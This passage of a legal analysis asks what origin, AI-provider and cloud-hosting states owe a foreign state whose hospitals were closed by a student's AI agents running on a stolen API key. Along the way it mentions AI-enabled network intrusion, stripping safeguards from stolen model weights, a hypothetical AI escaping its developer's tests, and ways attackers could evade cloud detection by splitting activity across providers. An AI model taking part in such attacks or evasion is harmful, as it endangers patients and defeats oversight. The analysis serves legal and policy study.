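The harder problem is that a state has a duty to stop an attack only if it knows about it, and the student's break-in lasted three hours. The victim state's investigators needed days to connect the break-in to the origin state, so even if they had notified that state immediately afterward, the notice would have arrived long after the break-in ended.

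The speed of an attack does not by itself excuse a state. In *Corfu Channel* the Court considered the possibility that somebody had laid the mines the night before the explosions, leaving too little time for a general warning to shipping. It still held that Albania should have warned the British ships, because its lookouts had seen them approaching almost two hours before the first one struck a mine, which was long enough to signal them. Unlike Albania, which knew about the minefield, the origin state knew nothing about the student.

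Governments have usually invoked due diligence over attackers such as ransomware gangs. A gang works for months or years, recruits people, launders money and has often drawn several foreign complaints, so its host government has many opportunities to notice it and intervene. A student with a stolen API key has no organization or premises and perhaps no history of attacks. Even a state that monitored its residents' connections would have seen little except encrypted traffic between a home and a rented server, because the agents ran in the compute state. To pick out that connection in advance, it would have had to monitor everyone's, which the 2021 guidance does not call for and human rights law might well forbid.

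Rule 7 is about ending operations, and the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty of prevention. Their reading roughly limits the duty to stopping attacks in progress. If that is all the duty means, AI has made it close to useless against individuals, because fewer of their attacks will last long enough for anyone to give notice.

There is better support for a duty to act afterwards. Under the 2021 guidance, states are expected to take reasonable steps to "detect, investigate and stop" wrongful activity, and an investigation can begin after the attack has finished. An old arbitration also supports such a duty, by analogy. In 1918 a dismissed worker at a mine in Mexico shot dead its American superintendent, Byron Janes, in front of witnesses. The authorities were slow to pursue the killer and never caught him. In 1925 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for failing to pursue and punish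 him, though not for the killing, and awarded Janes's family $12,000. The case is not a direct precedent, because Janes lived in Mexico and states owe particular duties to foreigners on their territory. Patients in another country are in a different position.

A duty to pass suitable laws in advance is harder to establish under general law. The *Alabama* arbitrators refused to accept inadequate legislation as an excuse, but they were applying rules the parties had agreed on for that case. *Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion require states to have working regulation, but they concern the environment. Treaties offer a firmer basis. Parties to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime must make unauthorised access to computers a crime and help one another collect evidence. The UN Convention against Cybercrime contains similar duties, but it comes into force only after 40 countries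 have ratified it. Russia's delegate said in July that 78 had signed. An adviser whose country shares one of these treaties with the origin state can ask for help under it without settling the dispute about due diligence.

The old duty works best at preventing repeat attacks, because a state that has been told about an attacker can no longer say it had nobody to watch.

### The origin state before the notice

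Two of the five conditions are met if the origin state accepts that closing the hospitals affected a right of the victim state, since the harm was plainly serious. The claim fails on the knowledge condition, because nobody has found any sign that an official of the origin state knew about the attack before or during the three hours.

The state did not have constructive knowledge of the attack either, because what it knew was not enough to mean that it should have foreseen it. The student had interned at a firm that works for the military, so some people connected with the state knew that the student understood computers, but the same is true of thousands of former interns. The answer would be different if the firm had told the police that the student was boasting about a plan to attack foreign hospitals. The police would then have had a name, an address and a reason to visit, and doing nothing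 would have been hard to defend.

Published reports can also give a state knowledge of attackers on its territory. One example is Anthropic's September report on GTG-10007, the group in the Chinese city of Changsha. China could reasonably want to check the report, since it comes from a company and not from an injured government. But a state that has read such a report will have trouble arguing that it did not know about the group if the same group attacks somebody else next year. As AI companies publish more of these reports, governments will be able to claim ignorance less often, even if they do no monitoring themselves.

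The origin state did not breach its duty by failing to prevent the first attack. The adviser should tell ministers this plainly, because the public will find it hard to accept that a state did nothing wrong when one of its residents closed their hospitals.

### The origin state after the notice

Suppose that on the sixth day the victim state sends the origin state the internet address the student used, the exact time, and log extracts from the AI company and the hospitals that show the same commands. The origin state now has the kind of notice norm 13(c) describes. Under the 2021 guidance, it should acknowledge the notice, but doing so does not mean it agrees with the contents.

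Most of what the state should do next is ordinary police work. It can ask the internet provider which customer was using the address, but it must do so quickly because providers delete such records. It can question the student, seize the computers, and check whether any agents are still running or still have access to the hospitals' systems. It can also find out whether the student has other stolen keys and pass on whatever would help the hospitals recover. Few governments could claim to be unable to match an address to a customer. One that was unable should say so and accept help, and doing so promptly would satisfy its duty.

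The origin state's investigation does not have to succeed, since the student may have destroyed the computers or left the country. Due diligence by itself also does not require the state to hand the student over. Extradition usually depends on a treaty, and many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. A serious investigation that ends in a weak case would probably be enough, but probably not if the police closed the file after a day, or if the military hired the student while officials were still promising to investigate.

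Even a clear failure to investigate may not bring the victim state much money. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay almost £844,000 for the ships and the casualties, because a warning would have prevented the loss. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the massacre, but refused compensation because nobody had shown that Serbia could have prevented it. By the sixth day the hospitals have reopened, and no investigation could undo the four days of cancelled operations. The origin state would therefore owe reparation for its neglect but probably not for the closure.

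Suppose the origin state ignores the notice, and two months later the student closes the hospitals again with a new stolen key. The second break-in takes three hours, like the first, but this time the origin state already knew who was likely to do it, and a police visit might have prevented it. If the duty binds the origin state, that state has breached it, and the victim state can also claim for the cancelled operations. The adviser should therefore send the first notice quickly and in writing, even if nobody expects a helpful reply.

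## What a state owes when it hosts the AI company

The student's agents took their directions from a model that a company in the provider state sells over the internet. The adviser's fifth question is whether the provider state owes the victim state anything as a result. The provider state had no part in the attack, and the student may never have been there. But it has more direct control over the company than any other government does. It can order the company to close an account or hand over records, and decide what the company may sell and on what terms.

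The victim state might complain that the provider state knew about an abuse of the model and did not get the company to suspend the attacker's access, preserve its logs or answer questions. It might also complain that the provider state let the company sell a dangerous product without adequate rules, even if no official knew about the student. The duty to act on a known abuse has the firmer legal basis, but it mostly helps after the damage is done. A duty to regulate AI companies in advance might have prevented the damage, but few governments would agree that they already have such a duty.

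### Acting on a known abuse

The legal basis is the same duty over a state's territory that the adviser considered for the origin state. The provider state can object that the attack did not come from its territory, because the model only produced text, while software on rented servers in the compute state sent the commands to the hospitals.

This objection is weak if the company runs the model on computers in the provider state. If a person there had dictated commands over the telephone for three hours, few lawyers would deny that the attack used the provider state's territory. A model's dictation seems no different. The objection is stronger if the company runs the model in a data centre abroad, because the provider state has authority over the company but not over the place where the model runs.

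The adviser can avoid this argument by relying on norm 13(h). The part that applied to the origin state concerns attacks from a state's own territory. Under another part, states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, wherever the attack comes from. The 2021 United Nations report gives health care as an example of critical infrastructure and leaves each state to decide what else counts. A state that receives a request should offer whatever help is practicable and within its means. It may turn to private companies for that help and does not have to guarantee a result. Here the most useful help would come from the AI company, so the provider state's main task would be to obtain it.

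The norm is voluntary, but the Budapest Convention binds its parties. It lets one party ask another to have stored data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while the requesting state prepares a formal request for the contents. The United States, Britain, France and Canada are parties, but China is not.

The best objection to a strict duty is that governments also request records for bad reasons. A government could call a dissident a hacker and ask for everything the dissident had typed into a chatbot. The provider state therefore needs time to check a request, and its courts may insist on it. That justifies a delay in handing over the contents of an account, but not in telling the company to keep the logs or to look into a key that someone has reported stolen.

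A state could not have done any of this during the student's three hours, but many campaigns last longer. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking activist both used stolen keys for weeks. In such cases, a notice in the first week would leave time to act. Closing one account does little to stop someone with a supply of keys, so the provider state should also ask the company to look for the same behaviour in other customers' accounts.

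### What the provider state knows

A state's duty to act depends on what it knows, and AI companies now publish a good deal about how attackers use their models. Any American official could read Anthropic's September 2026 report that criminals had been breaking into companies with Claude, but that does not mean the United States knew about each attack. A company's staff are not state organs, so the state does not automatically know what they know. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, rejects even a rebuttable presumption that a state knew unless it proves otherwise, though he recognises a duty to have known in some circumstances.

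For the duty to act, the provider state needs particulars, such as a key, an internet address and a time, because officials cannot identify which account to close from a general report that thieves steal API keys. General knowledge is enough for a duty to regulate. In its 2001 work on hazardous activities, the International Law Commission defined risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, and said that states must keep looking for activities that carry such risk. After the reports of 2026, a government that hosts a leading AI company could not plausibly say that break-ins of this kind were unforeseeable.

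If a state's responsibility depends on what it knows, a company that publishes its findings makes its host government easier to blame than a secretive company does. Governments can correct this by requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable models.

Some governments also test models themselves. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of Mythos within six days of the model's announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network without help. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the American government can review the strongest models under a framework that it finished in August 2026 and has kept private. Officials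 who review a model know far more about its dangers than the public does, but a victim state would struggle to prove what they knew because it cannot see the reviews.

### Regulating a risky industry in advance

The most detailed statement of a duty to regulate is in the Commission's 2001 *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Under Article 3, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent hazardous activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states, or at least to minimise the risk. The duty covers activities with a high probability of causing significant harm and those with a low probability of causing disaster. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. Selling a model that can break into hospital networks seems to meet these definitions because there are a great many customers, even though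 hardly any of them will attack a hospital.

The obstacle is Article 1, which limits the articles to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this limit mainly to keep out harm from governments' monetary and economic policies, but its explanation excludes much more. The harm has to arise from the physical nature of the activity, in response to a natural law, and not from somebody's later policy decision. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that it will blow up by accident, but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war, because storing them does not mean that anyone will.

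The student's attack resembles the war more than the accident because the harm did not come from any physical property of the model. That is true even though a student's crime is not a policy decision and cancelled operations physically harm patients. An AI system that escaped from a company's own tests would be more like the exploding stockpile.

The articles are not a treaty either. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only took note of them.

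The general duty behind the articles is older and may be broader. Kreuzer counts non-physical harm as relevant to it, and there are precedents for holding a state to account for how it regulates private companies. After chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted responsibility for failing to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. This was an admission to Germany, not a court ruling, and it concerned an accident, but it shows that a government has accepted that weak regulation can itself be a wrong.

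In the even older *Alabama* arbitration, the United States argued that a state's diligence should be in proportion to the importance of the matter and the state's strength. Britain argued for the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators, who refused to accept weak laws as an excuse, seem to have preferred the American definition. The United States was the victim in that case, but as the host of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it would now face the same argument.

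The best objection is that there is no agreement on what good AI regulation would be. The Commission treats accepted international standards as the reference point for judging whether a state's measures are suitable. Such standards exist for dams and chemical plants, but not for models that can both write software and break into it. A court would have to invent a standard and then blame the provider state for not having followed it. This is a good defence for a state that chose one reasonable approach over another, but a weaker one for a state that hosts a leading developer and has no rules at all.

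### Malicious tools and general-purpose ones

Norm 13(i) is the closest the UN norms come to a duty to regulate AI companies. Under it, states should protect the integrity of the supply chain for digital products and seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools and techniques. The 2021 report suggests that governments could require vendors to build safety and security into a product from design through its whole life, and set up independent certification.

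The word "malicious" makes the norm hard to apply to AI models. The report's examples include hidden functions and backdoors, which somebody puts into a product to harm its users. A model that most people use to write emails and software is not malicious in that sense. A kit built to make a model carry out attacks is malicious, and so is a service that resells access to a model after stripping out its safeguards. The provider state could therefore meet much of the norm by pursuing the people who sell kits and stolen keys, without deciding what the AI company may release.

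This norm is voluntary too. UNIDIR observed in June 2026 that governments at the UN still conflate voluntary expectations with binding rules. If an adviser does the same in a formal letter, the provider state can easily reply that the norm is not binding.

### The human-rights argument

Another possible basis for a host state's duty is the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use it to argue that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI. They start from the precautionary principle, which says that governments should not postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm because the science is uncertain. They add cases in which human-rights courts required states to control dangerous activities, such as a waste site close to people's homes,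 through licensing, supervision and safety rules. They conclude that states must act against the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

Druzin and colleagues' argument concerns extinction, while the adviser is dealing with a closed hospital network. This difference partly helps the adviser, who does not need the precautionary principle because there is no scientific uncertainty about whether people use AI to break into networks. Lawyers dispute whether the principle is binding outside environmental law, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact obligations are unclear.

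It is harder to establish that the provider state owes duties to patients in another country than to its own residents. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant harm to people abroad caused by activities in their territory. The UN Human Rights Committee has said something similar about companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. But the European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024, when it ruled inadmissible a climate complaint by young Portuguese people against 32 other countries because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. The United States has long maintained that its main human-rights treaty does not protect people outside US territory, and China has never ratified that treaty.

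Even where the duty applies, it is owed to the patients. A family whose relative died after a cancelled operation could rely on it in a complaint, if the provider state has accepted the jurisdiction of a body that can hear one. The victim state would probably gain more from using the argument in diplomacy than in litigation.

### Causation when a stranger misuses the tool

Even if the adviser overcomes these obstacles and shows that the provider state should have done more, a claim for compensation for the four days must also show that this failure caused the hospitals to close. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, distinguishes factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the connection is direct, foreseeable and significant enough to justify responsibility). He was writing in 2026 about states that deploy AI themselves, but the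 distinction also applies here.

To prove factual causation, the adviser has to show that the attack would not have happened without the provider state's neglect, not only that the student needed a model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule requiring companies to check unusual logins would have caught the stolen key 60% of the time, and that a student locked out of one model would have found another 70% of the time. The rule would then have prevented the attack only 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3). The more good models there are, the harder it is to blame the closure on any one state's rules. Bosnia lost its compensation claim over Srebrenica because of a similar gap in the proof.

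The student's free choice to commit a crime does not necessarily break the causal chain between the company's product and the harm to the hospitals. A duty to guard against misuse would be pointless if misuse always ended responsibility. In the *Alabama* case, Britain paid compensation for ships that a Confederate crew had sunk. Marques argues that it is hard to call attacks on AI systems unforeseeable when they use well-known methods, and stealing API keys is one such method.

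None of this affects whether the provider state breached its duty, which depends on its efforts. A state that did breach it might owe an acknowledgement and better behaviour in future, but little money.

A provider state will probably compare AI models with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as chemicals used in fertiliser and explosives. Selling fertiliser abroad does not make a government responsible for a bomb made from it. Where governments wanted stricter duties, they adopted explicit rules. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to control materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers conventional arms. No binding agreement of that kind covers AI models.

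The decision to sell access to an AI model is comparable to the decision to sell fertiliser. But a fertiliser seller loses sight of the product after the sale, while an AI company that runs its own model receives every request and can refuse the next one. The company is more like a firm that rents out a digger with a driver. If the driver notices that he is digging under a bank, the usefulness of diggers does not justify continuing.

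### What provider states do in practice

Governments have begun to control the strongest models. These controls matter to the adviser because they might protect the hospitals, and because they might be evidence that governments believe international law requires them to protect foreigners. A customary rule can't form without that belief, which lawyers call *opinio juris*.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Main concern |
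|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | Binding | Risks within the EU |
| US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Imposed in June 2026, lifted by early July | Binding while they lasted | US national security |
| US framework for the strongest new models | August 2026 | Voluntary and unpublished | Dangerous capabilities, especially in hacking |
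| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Companies' internal controls |
| Chinese talks on limiting foreign access to top models | Reported in July 2026 | None yet | Control of Chinese technology |

The EU's rules are the strictest. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Farrell notes that the AI Act's preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities and that the duties can begin as early as training if a company plans to sell the model in the EU. Companies do not need permission to release a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales, and it may use that power soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was studying answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that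 had hacked other firms. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research.

The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU. It mostly protects Europeans from models that foreign companies sell them, whereas the adviser claims that a state must protect foreigners from its own companies. A hospital outside Europe may still benefit, because a company that adds safeguards for European customers will often keep them for everyone.

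American policy has changed more abruptly. *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’* (Nayyar, 2026) starts with an executive order that expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. In June, soon after issuing it, Washington put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without consulting its allies. Press reports on the controls mentioned the models' capabilities, a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company with links to China. Anthropic could not restrict the models to Americans, so it switched both off for everyone. By early July Washington had lifted the controls. Fable 5 was then available to all of Anthropic's customers, but Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, reportedly more than 100 American companies and agencies.

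The framework that followed in August covers models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In the September accord, six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Better internal controls could make a stolen key less useful, but the accord is voluntary, so a foreign hospital cannot enforce it. The US government may become able to, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

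Nayyar notes that, according to reports in July, Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best models. Such limits would keep those models from some foreign attackers, but also from foreign hospitals that want to find security flaws in their own systems.

These measures are poor evidence that governments believe they owe a duty to other states. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) points out that domestic legislation is not itself *opinio juris*, though governments' justifications for it may count. The justifications here concern national security, the EU's own public and control over valuable technology. Other governments' reactions support this conclusion. When Washington restricted the Anthropic models, the French president called the controls "strictly nationalist" and complained about losing access, rather than welcoming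 them as protection for French hospitals.

The adviser can still use the June episode. A government whose order led a company to switch off two models worldwide cannot easily claim that it has no way to stop one customer's account. It also cannot claim that it saw no danger in models it had restricted on security grounds.

### Models nobody can switch off

All of this assumes that the company runs the model. If it publishes the model's weights, or parameters, it has no accounts to suspend or logs to preserve, and it cannot take the copies back. A duty to act on known abuse would then achieve almost nothing, so any useful duty has to apply before release.

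Under the Commission's work on hazardous activities, a safe activity can become hazardous later. A reservoir may become dangerous after an earthquake, for example, and its operator must then take precautions. A company that runs its own model is in the same position when somebody discovers a new way to misuse the model. But nobody operates all the copies of an open-weight model, so a state cannot tell any one operator to make them all safer.

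A developer could try to reduce the danger before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, but that would probably not be enough on its own. A model that is good at software is likely to be good at attacking software anyway, and somebody with the weights may be able to train some of the missing knowledge back in.

Filtering may still be worth having, and a government could require it. But a provider state that did might meet a reasonable standard of care and still host the developer of a capable hacking tool.

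There is a reasonable case against going further and banning the release of such models. Defenders use open models too, and June's events gave governments outside the United States and China, possibly including the victim state's, a reason to want models that nobody abroad can switch off. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and to reduce them where possible, would be easier to defend than a duty to forbid publication, but it would still be a new rule. The Biden administration issued the first American export control on the weights of advanced models in January 2025. It did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

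A provider state must also consider theft. Kurosaki notes that attackers who steal a closed model's weights can strip out its safeguards, and that nobody can recall the stolen weights. For the victim of a later attack, a stolen model is much the same as a published one, except that the provider state might have prevented the theft by requiring better security.

### The provider state in the hospital case

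The provider state did not breach a duty to act on known abuse before or during the attack, because no official knew about the stolen key. The company had not noticed the theft either, and even if it had, its knowledge would not have counted as the state's. The company probably could not have told the state anything useful within three hours.

After the attack, the company agrees to share its records, so the victim state has not yet needed the provider state's help. The adviser should still ask for it, because the company may change its mind and a foreign court may want the records to arrive through official channels. The request should cite norm 13(h) and any treaty the two states share, and ask the provider state to make sure the company keeps the logs, cancels the key and searches other accounts for the same pattern of use. If the provider state replies within a few days and the company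 does these things, the provider state has done what anyone could reasonably expect.

Suppose instead that the provider state ignores the request, the company does nothing, and the student closes the hospitals again through another of the company's customers. If due diligence binds the provider state, there is a serious argument that it broke the law. The argument is weaker than the one against an origin state that ignored a notice, because police in the origin state could have taken the student's computers, while the provider state could only have made one company harder to use.

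The claim that the provider state should have regulated the company in advance is weaker still. The adviser would have to say which rule was missing. Identity checks on new customers would not have helped, because the account belonged to a genuine customer. A rule requiring companies to investigate when a key is suddenly used from a new country might have helped, but no international standard requires this, and the student could have turned to another model. If the student had used an open-weight model at home, failure to regulate would be the only claim left against the provider state.

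The adviser can tell ministers that the provider state owes the victim state a prompt and honest response to its requests, under a treaty if they share one and otherwise probably as a matter of good conduct. It does not owe compensation for the cancelled operations. If ministers think states should have to regulate their AI companies to protect people abroad, they would do better to propose that rule to other governments than to claim that the provider state has already broken it.

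## What a state owes when it hosts the computing power

The agents that broke into the hospitals ran on servers that the student had rented in the compute state. Investigators had the address of one server on the first morning, days before they learned of the student. The compute state is therefore the first foreign government the victim state can ask for help, and the adviser's sixth question is whether the compute state is obliged to give it. The answer depends partly on what the company that rents out the servers can find out about its customers.

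### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company rents out computers in its data centres over the internet. It has at least its customers' billing information and basic technical data on how they use its hardware (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). It knows when a customer started a machine, how hard the machine worked and which card was charged. It can probably tell whether a customer is training a large AI model or running a finished one. It also carries the traffic, so it can record which internet addresses a server contacted and how much data the server exchanged with each.

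A computing provider usually cannot see what its customers are working on. Heim and colleagues say that a provider cannot check details, such as which data a customer used to train a model, without looking at the customer's code and data. Customers expect it not to look, and most of their traffic is encrypted. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which hides a customer's data from the provider even while the machine is processing it.

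In the hospital case, the company could have seen a new customer rent a small server, send a stream of encrypted requests to an AI company, and make thousands of connections to hospitals in another country. A security firm that the hospitals had hired to test their defences would look much the same.

### Thresholds that miss attacks

In January 2021 an American executive order on malicious cyber activity called for rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Egan and Heim (2023) later applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to know who was training the most powerful models, and were concerned that Chinese organisations could rent the advanced chips that American export controls stopped them from buying. They proposed that computing providers verify who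 their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks must. To avoid burdening smaller customers, they suggested that the checks start at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

A rough calculation puts the student's attack far below such a threshold. Suppose 20 agents work for three hours, each taking a step about every 20 seconds, and each step passes 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) through the model. That is about 10,000 steps and a billion tokens. A large model needs roughly a trillion calculations per token, so the whole attack takes about 10²¹ calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, about 100,000 times as many.

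| Work | Calculations, roughly | Compared with the 2023 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training run at the threshold | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| The AI model's part in the hospital attack | 10²¹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A rented server's part, at most | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 billion |

The last row matters most to the compute state. The model ran in the AI company's data centre, while the rented server only ran the agents' software and passed messages back and forth. An ordinary server doing a trillion calculations a second would do about 10¹⁶ in three hours, and it needs no AI chips.

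If the student had run an open-weight model on rented chips instead, the state hosting the chips would also have hosted the model, but the bill would still have been small. Renting eight advanced chips for three hours would cost $72, assuming $3 per chip per hour. By comparison, Egan and Heim put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the attack would mean checking almost everyone who rents a server. Egan and Heim excluded the running of trained models from their scheme and acknowledged that weaker models could already help with cyberattacks. They thought governments should deal with those risks by other means, such as working with industry on malicious cyber activity.

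### From training rules to due diligence

Heim and colleagues gave cloud companies a broader role, as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They compared these companies to airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding. They too focused mainly on the largest AI systems.

Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026), an abstract for a legal paper, connects these proposals to international law. It covers "grey-zone" harm, meaning hostile operations, such as hacking or propaganda, that stay below the level at which the rules on force or intervention clearly apply. Luo argues that due diligence can provide the legal duty and that control over computing power can provide the practical tools. States would meet this duty by regulating cloud companies. How much a state should require of them would depend on how likely and how severe the harm is, what the state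 knows, and how much control the company has over the customer.

The framework is well suited to a state that hosts computing power because it requires effort in proportion to control. Luo applies the duty of due diligence only where it already exists, so the framework does not settle whether that duty binds states in cyberspace. Luo lists four tools: identifying customers, preserving records, reporting defined high-risk activity, and suspending or restricting access. The research behind the framework was mainly about training runs, so a host state would have to adapt these tools to ordinary servers.

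### Checking who the customer is

The United States came close to requiring identity checks for ordinary servers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they rented. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains that Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers to get American internet addresses, because the law bars the National Security Agency from monitoring American networks.

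Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* notes that the proposal would also have required foreign resellers to check customers' identities and companies to report certain transactions involving large AI models. According to the law firm WSGR, the department could then have blocked or restricted customers it suspected of malicious activity.

The Department of Commerce appears never to have finished its know-your-customer rule for AI cloud services. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The rule was based on the 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

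Cost was one reason for caution. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime, though that covers far more than identity checks. They expected their own scheme to be cheap because it would apply to only a handful of very large customers, an advantage that a rule covering every rented server would not have.

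Criminals would also find ways around identity checks. Banks have struggled to identify customers who hide behind shell companies. Many banks also did not comply with the American bank-reporting law in its early years, until a $500,000 penalty in 1985 led them to do so. A student who can steal an API key can probably steal a cloud account too, and the verified name on it would then lead investigators to another innocent customer.

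The privacy objection is harder to answer. A dissident who runs a website from abroad has good reason not to give a passport to a hosting company, and a large collection of passport scans would attract thieves. A state that does not require identity checks for small servers has therefore not clearly failed to take reasonable steps.

### Keeping records

A duty to keep records is less demanding for everyone. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and other business purposes, and that it helps investigators after an incident. For the hospital attack, the most useful records would be the addresses used to log in to the server and the payment details.

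Storing connection logs for ordinary customers costs far less than verifying their identities. An attacker can make these logs less useful by renting servers in several countries and connecting through each in turn, so that each company's logs trace the connection back only one step. Some hosting companies attract customers by promising to keep no logs, and a state could reasonably forbid that.

Courts have limited how much data governments can make companies keep. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies store data about everyone's communications for at least six months. Heim and colleagues suggest that companies give regulators only general usage data on request and keep the details confidential unless an investigation or a court needs them. Storing data for a few months would cover most cases, because the victims of an attack like this one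 notice it immediately, but it would miss spying that goes undetected for a year.

### Reporting suspicious use

Governments could also require cloud companies to report certain activity even if no one has complained. Reportable AI training is fairly simple to define, because the definition can refer to the amount of computing used. A definition of reportable attacks would have to describe behaviour, such as a new account whose server scans thousands of foreign addresses and then sends a lot of data to one hospital.

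The main drawback would be false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that one rented server in a million takes part in a serious attack, and that a detector catches 99% of those but wrongly flags one innocent server in a thousand. It would flag about a thousand innocent servers for every attacking server. Officials would soon stop reading the reports, or would investigate many security testers and researchers.

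Attackers could also adapt by splitting up their activity, as bank customers did when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Agents could spread their scanning across ten cloud companies. The companies might have to share information to detect this, and Egan and Heim warn that competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another.

Reporting is also the measure a repressive government would most want, because whoever defines "high-risk" decides whose activity it covers. The compute state has a weak case for imposing a general duty to report, but a better one for requiring a company to tell the authorities when it has already concluded that a customer is attacking a hospital.

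### Switching a server off

Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a particular customer as highly feasible for a cloud company, because companies control their own hardware and do this routinely. Companies cannot currently shut down only the machines that run a particular model without looking at customers' code or data.

Suspending a server on notice does little harm unless somebody makes a mistake. Attackers often work from machines they have broken into, so the suspended server may belong to a clinic that doesn't know it is being used in an attack. A false notice could take a newspaper offline. Governments can limit the damage by requiring evidence in the notice, keeping the first suspension short and giving the customer a quick way to object.

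An attacker can rent another server elsewhere within minutes, and three hours leave little time for any notice. Suspension is more useful against campaigns that last for weeks, and against whatever an attacker leaves running after the break-in. The company should copy the server's disk before it disconnects anything, because the agents may have left their working notes on it and deleting the machine may destroy the best evidence.

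### The American rule on remote access

The United States now regulates foreign use of computing power directly, though for another purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies to anyone, anywhere in the world, who resells the chips or later changes their use.

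A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Total processing performance measures chips' speed, taking account of the precision of their calculations. Data centres that share work as one system are counted together. Operators that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

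The US interim final rule on remote access to supercomputing changes an earlier position. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, decided in 2009 that those controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore use chips in third countries that they could not have imported.

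The BIS (2026) announcement says the rule should stop people from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and refers to threats to American national security. It does not mention people whom a data centre's customers might attack, so the rule is poor evidence that the United States believes it owes foreign victims anything.

American export rules make it harder for a state that hosts many American chips to claim that checking customers is impracticable. A data-centre operator that wants the chips now has to know where its largest customers' parent companies are and how much computing they use. An earlier Federal Register rule, from January 2026, allowed certain chip sales to China only if the buyer ran strict customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. But these checks sort customers by nationality and size, and an individual with one small server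 passes both. Even an attacker running a model on eight H100s would use about 1% of the size threshold.

### Data passing through

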